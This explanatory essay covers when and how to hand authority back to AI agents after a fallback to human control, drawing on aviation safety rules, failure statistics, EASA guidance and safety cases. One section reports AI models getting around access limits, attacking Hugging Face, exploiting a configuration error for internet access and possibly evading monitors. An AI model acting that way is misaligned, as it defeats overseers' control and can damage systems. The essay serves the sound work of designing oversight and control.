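Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it safely. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand errors and faults as far as possible, and mentions backup plans as one way to do this. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

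None of these duties applies yet. Most were due in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An ordinary refund desk probably falls outside both groups.

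The articles mainly cover control of the AI system, not how to continue the work without it. A recruitment agency could have a well-trained overseer and a reliable stop button, but nobody who could read the applications after the overseer stops the system.

Financial firms in the EU have a stricter duty. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required them to test their continuity plans for important computer services at least once a year, and to plan how they would leave any supplier that an important function depends on. The law covers computer services in general, so it probably applies to an AI model that a bank relies on for an important function.

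The main official guidance on AI in industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and power stations, is voluntary. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from other countries, warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It advises companies to keep people responsible for safety decisions, build in ways for the AI to fail safely, and include AI failures in their incident plans. Many plants already have separate shutdown systems that close valves or cut power when pressure or temperature passes a limit. These can make a plant safe without AI, but operators still have to know how to restart it and run it by hand.

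## Giving authority back after a reversion

After an outage of the AI service, the refund desk has to decide when its AI systems may issue refunds again. They could resume as soon as the service responds, or the desk could latch the reversion, so that employees keep the work until one of them hands it back.

Automatic return is quick and needs nobody on duty, which is useful if the fault was brief or the alarm was false. But the program that restores authority may detect only one symptom of the fault, and if that symptom disappears while the cause remains, the program gives authority back to a faulty system. A latch keeps the system reverted until a person resets it. This gives the person a chance to notice the remaining fault, but the work goes slowly until they are free to look.

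Electricity companies combine automatic and manual resets on overhead power lines. After a fault, a switch called a recloser disconnects the line and reconnects it moments later, because many faults are brief, such as a branch blowing against a wire. If the fault is still there after a few attempts, the line stays off until a worker resets the switch. The refund desk could similarly return authority to the AI automatically after the first two reversions each day, and require a person to restore it after the third.

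### Separate thresholds for going down and coming up

Suppose the company lets its maintenance agent return automatically from one reversion, the drop to Approval when monitoring data is more than ten minutes old. A program checks the age of the data every five minutes. On a day when the network is slow, it finds these ages, in minutes:

8, 11, 9, 12, 9, 11, 6, 3, 2.

If the agent uses ten minutes as the threshold for both stepping down and returning, it changes level six times in 40 minutes. Each change can interrupt a job or send an engineer approval requests that disappear before she has read them. If the agent instead returns only when the data is less than four minutes old, it changes level twice, stepping down when the data is first 11 minutes old and returning when it is 3 minutes old. While the data is between four and ten minutes old, the agent stays at its current level.

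Engineers call this gap hysteresis. A thermostat, for example, might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. The gap has to be wider than the measurement's normal fluctuations, but a wide gap keeps the agent at the lower level longer than necessary. In the example, the agent still needs approval at three checks (9, 9 and 6 minutes) even though the data is within the original limit. The company could also require half an hour of fresh data before the agent returns to the higher level, in case the monitoring service keeps recovering for a few minutes and failing again.

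Two thresholds prevent rapid switching, but they don't help if the measurement itself is wrong.

### The flight directors on Air France flight 447

The flight director on an A330 is a pair of green bars in the centre of each pilot's main display that show how to move the stick to follow the path the automatic system has calculated. When flight 447 lost its speed measurements, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the pilots could re-engage them only by pressing a button. The flight directors stayed switched on, but their bars disappeared when the data failed the computers' checks and reappeared when it passed. This happened several times without any action by the crew.

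The BEA concludes that this difference probably played a role in the accident. Because the bars had disappeared when the data was bad, their return implied that they were valid again. They could also return in a different mode, with a different target, which the pilots could discover only by reading a separate part of the display. Few people would think to do that under stress. During the stall warning, the bars also showed commands that contradicted what the pilots needed to do.

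The bars' influence on the pilots is uncertain, because the flight recorder did not store the bars' position and the BEA isn't sure that the crew noticed them coming and going or followed them. The BEA still asked for a review of when the crew should have to act before the flight directors re-engage. Having to press a button would give the pilots a reason to check the mode and ask whether the commands made sense.

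The same thing could happen with an AI system that only gives advice. If the maintenance agent's suggestions disappeared from an engineer's screen whenever its data was bad, she would have good reason to trust the ones she could see.

### Thirty seconds of reliable speed

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA (2010), had already addressed a related problem in a December 2010 directive for the A330 and A340. The American version, in the Federal Register (2011), explains that after all the airspeed sources have disagreed, two may begin to give similar readings while both are still wrong. The computers would then show the flight director bars again and let the pilots re-engage the autopilot, which might pitch the aircraft up or down abruptly.

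The directive changed what pilots must do after the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnect and the controls revert to alternate law. They must leave both systems off, ignore the flight directors even if the bars have come back, and compare all the speed indications. They may re-engage the automation once at least two air-data units have given reliable speeds for at least 30 seconds and the aircraft is stable on its intended path.

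The speeds have to be reliable, not just in agreement. According to the BEA, ice crystals usually disturb a speed probe for one or two minutes, so two blocked probes could agree for 30 seconds and both be wrong. Pilots also need other evidence, such as whether the speed is plausible for the aircraft's nose attitude and engine thrust.

The condition about the flight path concerns the aircraft, not the sensors. Taking over during a steep climb is harder for an autopilot than taking over in level flight. Similarly, even after the original fault has gone, the maintenance agent should get its authority back only when the website is working and no server is half-patched.

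A written procedure works only if pilots remember it just after a surprise. Regulators later moved part of it into software. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2012-0271* (2012) required new flight control software on a tanker version of the A330 to block the autopilot while airspeed readings are unreliable, and it cancelled the crew procedure for those aircraft. An American rule also required new software in all three primary flight computers to prevent the autopilot from re-engaging, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. But this protection depends on the computers detecting unreliable airspeed readings, which was the weakness in the original design.

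### A working connection and a predicted switch

The solar telescope run by Tong and colleagues drops to a simpler mode after three failed calls in a row to its language model and returns to full operation after one successful call. This makes returning easier than dropping, whereas preventing rapid switching requires returning to be harder. If half the calls failed at random, the telescope would drop after 14 calls on average and return after two. Requiring ten successes in a row before returning would keep it in the simpler mode for an average of about 2,000 calls at that failure rate, but only about 11 if 1% of calls failed.

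Rapid switching may do little harm to a telescope, because separate safety checks still apply to every command and the system logs each mode change. But if the model had been choosing the wrong targets before the connection failed, one successful call would restore its authority to choose targets.

Neural Simplex, the version of Simplex that returns control to a neural network after its backup has taken over, has a more demanding rule. Phan and colleagues define one condition for switching to the backup and another for switching back. Call them *F*(*s*, *a*) and *B*(*s*), where *s* is the machine's state and *a* is the network's proposed command. They require that

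if *B*(*s*) is true, then *F*(*s*, *a*) is false for every command *a*.

The network therefore can't regain control in a state where its first command would trigger the backup again. To keep the backup from taking over again soon afterwards, Phan and colleagues make *B* stricter still. For a simulated rover, they return control only when the rover is more than a set distance from the boundary at which the backup would take over. For a pendulum and an artificial pancreas, they simulate the network in control for a number of steps and return control only if it would not trigger the backup in that time. The exact distance or number of steps had little effect on the systems' behaviour.

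Returning too early can't make the machine unsafe, because the condition for switching to the backup still applies afterwards. It only causes another switch.

The simulation tests what the network would do next, which the telescope's successful call does not. Suppose the backup has stopped a robot one metre from a wall. If the network would drive towards the wall again, the simulation predicts another switch and the backup keeps control. If the network would turn away, the backup can return control to it. The test requires a good model of the machine. The maintenance agent could try its next changes on a copy of the servers, but an agent negotiating a contract has no such copy of the supplier.

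### How OpenAI restored access to a model it had paused

In 2026, OpenAI paused its employees' access to a model that it had trained to work alone for long periods, because the model had found ways around limits on what it could reach. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the changes made before limited access resumed. OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests and trained the model further, partly to remember instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause a session.

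OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low in severity. It reports no serious circumvention in the first several weeks after access resumed.

The replays are much better evidence than a restored connection, because they test the behaviour that caused the pause. But OpenAI gives no counts and graded its own results. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process that the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, so it was partly luck that it did no damage, though it may have been a minor matter on that machine.

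OpenAI also notes that a replay won't always reproduce the original mistake, because the model's behaviour is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. A clean replay may therefore not show that the new version is any better. If the old version repeats its mistake in 60% of replays, a new version that is just as faulty would produce five clean replays in a row only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). If the rate is 10%, it would do so 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Engineers should therefore replay the old version first, to find out how many clean replays of the new one they need.

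The monitor's pause is latched, but the user can release it after deciding that the alarm was false. That user is probably also the person who wants the job finished. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a stricter rule for the most serious alerts in the company's own research. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. By contrast, a user who is unsure about a paused session can continue it.

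The same document describes a return in stages. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It first restored a limited, more secure way to execute code, then decided separately whether each kind of work could resume. It kept the largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence about the models' behaviour from smaller runs.

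OpenAI had to stop training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it had AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. Trying to break the safeguards can reveal unknown faults, which replaying old failures is unlikely to do.

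METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### When nobody knows the cause

If the maintenance agent failed because a password had expired, an engineer can renew the password and check that it works. Often, though, she knows only that the agent did something wrong. Restarting it sometimes helps if the problem built up during a long session. But the restarted agent has the same model and instructions and will read the same logs, so it may make the same mistake. It may also succeed by chance, even though no one has fixed the cause.

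The maintenance agent's reversions call for different evidence:

| Reason for the reversion | Weak evidence for returning | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The monitoring data was too old | One fresh reading | Half an hour of fresh data that matches a direct check of the website |
| The gateway refused three requests in a row | The gateway allows the next request | An engineer has read the three requests and knows whether the agent or the rule was wrong |
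| An attempt to undo a change failed | The website works again | The agent handles the same failure correctly in repeated trials on a copy of the servers |
| Nobody checked in on time | Somebody clicks "resume" | Somebody has read what the agent did since the last check |

If the cause of the reversion is still unknown, the agent should regain authority one level at a time. At Read-only, engineers can compare its suggestions with what they did themselves. At Approval, they should check whether the changes they accepted worked, because a long run of approvals is weak evidence by itself.

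How long the agent stays at each level should depend on how long its mistakes take to appear. The agent's wrong diagnosis of the slow website went unnoticed until Monday, so a successful Friday afternoon is little reason to restore its authority for the weekend.

Waiting that long is hard because the backlog grows by 180 claims an hour while employees do the refund desk's work by hand. A manager will be tempted to switch the AI systems back on as soon as they respond. The company should set the conditions for return when it sets the triggers, before there is a backlog, and give the decision to somebody who isn't responsible for clearing it.

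## Putting a number on failure

Whoever restores authority to the refund desk's AI systems has to judge how much good behaviour is enough. Airliner regulators answer a similar question partly with numbers. They limit how often each possible failure may happen, based on how bad it would be.

### Worse failures must be rarer

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which advises manufacturers on meeting the American rules, sorts failure conditions into five classes. A failure condition is the effect that one or more failures have on the aircraft and the people in or near it, so different failures can lead to the same condition.

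| Class | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour | Once in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | – |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | 1,000 hours |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or much smaller safety margins | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to be relied on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |
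| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion hours |

These limits help determine which degraded modes a manufacturer may offer. Suppose a reversion adds enough to the crew's work to count as a major condition, and would happen once in 10,000 hours, ten times as often as the limit allows. The manufacturer can make the faults behind it rarer, perhaps by adding a sensor, or make the mode easier to fly so that the reversion counts as minor. The lowest modes are allowed to be hard to fly because the aircraft should almost never need them.

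No single failure, however improbable, may cause a catastrophe. The FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. By that definition, an agent and a reviewer model whose errors overlap could not be the only safeguards against a catastrophe.

If a fault could go unnoticed and later combine with another to cause a hazardous or catastrophic condition, the aircraft manufacturer should first try to make it detectable. Where that is impractical, one accepted limit is that the fault's rate multiplied by the time between checks must not exceed 1/1,000. The short program that withdraws the maintenance agent's write access had a 1% chance of breaking each month, so engineers would have to test it about every three days to meet this limit (0.01 per month × 0.1 months = 0.001).

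People can be badly hurt even when a system meets these limits. The ATSB classed the dive on Qantas flight 72, which injured at least 119 people, as hazardous rather than catastrophic. One such event in over 28 million flight hours is a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which was within the permitted range.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, the British aviation authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that about a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. It wanted Concorde's systems to do no worse. Adding up the probabilities of every catastrophic condition was impractical, so the authority assumed that there were at most 100 and gave each an equal share:

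10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives another derivation. If an airline type has 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, the fleet flies about ten million hours. With 100 possible catastrophic conditions, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, about one accident would be expected in the life of the type. Some types now have thousands of aircraft, and the same calculation for a fleet of 3,000 gives 30 accidents. Rushby notes that recent types have a better safety record than the older ones used for the estimate. The FAA says that its figures are not goals for the accident rate, and that a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

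### What the calculation leaves out

Manufacturers can use the record of a sensor or a pump to estimate how often it fails, and then calculate how often particular combinations of failures will occur. The FAA accepts that these records are imprecise, so for the two most serious classes of failure, a result up to three times the limit can still pass.

Software fails when the aircraft meets a situation that the programmers handled wrongly, not because it wears out, and every copy contains the same mistake. Manufacturers therefore follow a development process that becomes more demanding as the consequences of failure get worse, rather than measuring a failure rate. The 1992 edition of the main guidelines, DO-178B, sets 66 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 28 for software whose failure would be minor. Most concern plans, reviews, tests and records that trace each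 requirement to the code. Rushby calls this a conundrum because the targets are failure rates, while the objectives all concern correctness.

The calculation also excludes crew errors, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on them. If specialists judge that pilots will recognise an alert and can respond without excessive work, analysts assume that the pilots will respond correctly.

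Boeing rated an unintended activation of one flight control function on the 737 MAX as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognise and counter it quickly. That assumption failed on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, when a false angle-of-attack reading activated the function repeatedly. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Rushby had written in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. The 737 MAX's software did what its specification required, so the crashes ended that record only if a bad specification counts as a software error.

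### Why nobody can test for one in a billion

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

The same approximation works for hours of operation:

| Rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 1,000 copies running day and night |
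|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 342 years |

Airbus's fly-by-wire fleet had flown 40 million hours by 2006. If a particular failure had never occurred in that time, that would show only that its rate was below about 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, which is 75 times the limit for a catastrophic condition.

Butler and Finelli, who published a journal version of their argument in 1993, considered two ways around the problem. Engineers can record each failure, fix its cause and extrapolate the improving trend, but the trend would have to continue far beyond any rate they had observed. They can also combine several less reliable programs, but that again requires the untestable assumption that the programs fail independently.

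Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record should mean to somebody who knows nothing else about a system. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible at the start, then after *t* hours without failure the chance of surviving another *s* hours is

*t* / (*t* + *s*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is only 50%. Any further confidence has to come from other evidence, such as a formal proof, a good development process or experience with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that this evidence also falls far short of justifying a failure rate such as 10⁻⁹ per hour.

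Rushby describes an idea, developed by Littlewood and others, that may explain what a careful process adds. Evidence of correctness can raise the probability that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Suppose engineers are 90% confident of this, and let *x* be the chance that an imperfect version survives *t* hours. After *t* hours without failure, the chance of a failure in the next *t* hours is

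0.1*x*(1 − *x*) / (0.9 + 0.1*x*).

This chance of failure is never more than about 2.6%, compared with 50% for the person who knew nothing else. An imperfect program that fails often would probably have failed already, and one that fails rarely will probably last a while longer. The weak point is the 90%, a judgement that nobody can measure.

The idea could help with the gateway between the agent and the company's servers, if the gateway is a small program with a short specification. It doesn't help with the agent itself, because engineers already know that the agent sometimes fails and so can't be perfect.

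### What a company can show about its own agent

Most agents don't need to be as reliable as an airliner. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the maintenance agent's patch installations fail, the company needs about 300 installations in a row without a failure. If one fails, the company needs about 475 in total. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 installations without a failure, or 75 days at 40 a day.

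The agent also has to stay the same for those 75 days. If the company installs a new model on day 60, the earlier patches are evidence about a different system. The company has to notice the failures, too. If its checks catch only half of them, 300 apparently clean patches show a failure rate below 2%, not 1%. The trials should also be independent. Applying the same patch to 300 identical servers is closer to a single trial.

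Small samples are a problem for published error rates as well, and they explain the wide range, from 9% to 30%, around auto mode's first reported miss rate. The range contains every true rate *p* for which nine misses in 52 cases is within 1.96 standard errors, so its ends satisfy

|9/52 − *p*| = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/52).

The classifier would miss one overeager action in 11 at the lower end of the range and nearly one in three at the upper end. Narrowing the range to two percentage points either side of the estimate would take about 1,400 cases. Those would be hard to collect because someone has to find each action that went too far.

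### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of how well agents work alone is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Kwa, West and colleagues gave agents tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long each would take skilled people. Agents succeeded less often on tasks that took people longer, and the researchers fitted a curve relating success rate to this human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes.

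The horizons have grown quickly since then. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

An 80% success rate is still low for work that nobody checks. If the curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet continued in the same way, success would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 40 seconds, and 99.9% on tasks of about four seconds. These extrapolations probably mean little. At 99%, a scoring mistake in one task out of a hundred would affect the result as much as all the agent's real failures.

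A horizon gives only a rough failure rate. If an agent fails half of its 16-hour tasks and failure is equally likely in every hour, its failure rate is about 4% per hour, which is over 4,000 times the aviation limit for a major failure condition.

But the two figures measure different things. A time horizon is measured in hours of human work, which an agent may finish in minutes. A failure means only that the agent didn't complete the task, so stopping harmlessly counts the same as deleting a database. An 80% success rate also doesn't show whether the agent fails one attempt in five at every task or always fails the same fifth of tasks. If it always fails the same tasks, a company could keep those for people, but if the failures are spread across every task, it would need some way to detect each one.

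To get figures like those in aviation, the company would have to count failures in its own service and sort them by severity. For the maintenance agent, it could record how many hours the agent was in charge, how often the website slowed down or stopped, and how often customers' data was lost.

### How EASA approaches learned systems

A neural network has no specification that programmers can check line by line, so the usual process for aircraft software doesn't fit it well. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes the rules it is developing. EASA classifies AI by its relationship with the people who use it. Level 0 covers information processing with no link to decisions. At Level 1, the AI assists a person. At Level 2, it makes decisions or acts automatically while a person oversees it, and at Level 3 it works with little or no human intervention in real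 time. A refund system that paid claims overnight with nobody watching would be at Level 3 if these levels applied to it.

In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from labelled or unlabelled data. EASA plans to add generative AI, which includes language models, later, so the proposal does not yet cover an agent built on a language model, even in a supervised role.

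A second proposal, due in 2026, is meant to apply this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. In September 2026, EASA's list of recent publications included a draft update of its technical guidance, published that June, but not the second proposal.

For learned systems, EASA wants evidence about the data as well as the program. Developers must explain how they selected and labelled the data, and whether it represents the conditions in which the system will work. They must also show that performance carries over to new inputs and holds up under disturbances, and monitor the system in service. The amount of evidence depends on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. Similarly, ordinary aircraft software requires a more demanding process when the consequences of failure are worse.

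It is doubtful that such a process can support a very low failure rate. One example in EASA's 2024 technical guidance is a visual landing guidance system. The runway finder that Dario and colleagues tested does similar work, and by their strict standard it was wrong on a fifth of the images. Better data would probably reduce that error rate, but reaching one error in ten million would almost certainly require other parts of the aircraft to catch the network's mistakes.

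Under EASA's approach to AI tools inside aviation companies, a tool may not need approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on the output without that check. By this rule, the shop could let an agent draft the plan for its database migration with little evidence about the agent, provided that an engineer checks every step. It would need much more evidence before letting the agent carry out a plan that nobody had read. EASA also warns that putting a person in the loop is not enough, and asks whether the person could realistically do what is expected of them when something goes wrong.

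### Safety cases

When developers can't show a probability of failure, they can still explain why they think a system is safe. A safety case states a claim, the evidence for it and the argument that connects them. Rushby compares this with certification by standards, which specify the evidence but usually leave the argument unstated. A standard can therefore require too little evidence in some area without anyone noticing. Standards do contain years of shared experience, but that experience doesn't yet exist for agents. A safety case can be written even for one unusual system.

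For example, the company might claim that the maintenance agent can't permanently destroy customer data if somebody notices the mistake within 30 days.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can move data to a holding area but can't erase it | The permissions of its account, and a test in which it tries to erase records | A file it can read contains an administrator's password |
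| The holding area keeps everything for 30 days | Engineers restore a random sample every month | The storage fills up and drops the oldest records early |
| Overwritten values survive too | Engineers blank 100 test addresses and recover them | The company adds a database that the gateway doesn't cover |

None of these steps requires knowing the model's failure rate, because the argument's premise is that the agent will eventually try to erase something important. Aircraft designers likewise assume that any single part will fail.

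*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes arguments that outside controls would prevent a catastrophe from arguments that the AI system can be trusted to behave well. The example in the table relies on controls. A claim that the agent will find the real reason the website is slow would depend on the agent itself, and the evidence for that kind of claim is much weaker.

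A safety case can also be badly wrong. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found the aircraft's safety case worthless, as Rushby notes. The review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and that their work had become a paperwork exercise. A company would do better to give its safety case to somebody with no stake in the launch and ask them to fill in the table's last column.

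### Ladders without a certified failure rate

Aviation's history suggests that stepped reversion is worth copying even before agents have known failure rates. Regulators were already assessing whether aircraft could survive any single fault before the FAA attached probabilities to system failures in 1982. The FAA added the probabilities because aircraft were becoming more complex, and it intended them to supplement engineering judgement. Backup systems, separation between parts, failure warnings and crew procedures are all useful without a failure probability such as 10⁻⁹.

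Anaesthetists also use a ladder of fallbacks. Under the British Difficult Airway Society's 2015 guidelines, an anaesthetist who can't pass a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe after a set number of attempts declares failure. The anaesthetist then tries a device that sits above the windpipe, then a face mask, and if those fail, cuts an opening in the front of the neck. The limit on attempts is useful because people under stress tend to keep repeating what isn't working. The ladder has triggers, an announcement, a last mode and a trained person, but nobody has certified how often each step fails.

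Without failure rates, a company can't calculate the total risk or prove that its ladder has enough steps, but it can still decide how often it would tolerate each kind of failure. For its refund desk, it might accept a few wrong refunds a day of up to $100 each and one lost working day a year, but require at least two independent failures before anyone could leak every customer's bank details. It can check the limit on wrong refunds against its records within weeks, and the limit on lost days within a few years. Its records will never cover enough time to show that the leak is rare enough, so it has to rely on the design, for example by keeping the bank details on a computer the AI systems can't reach.
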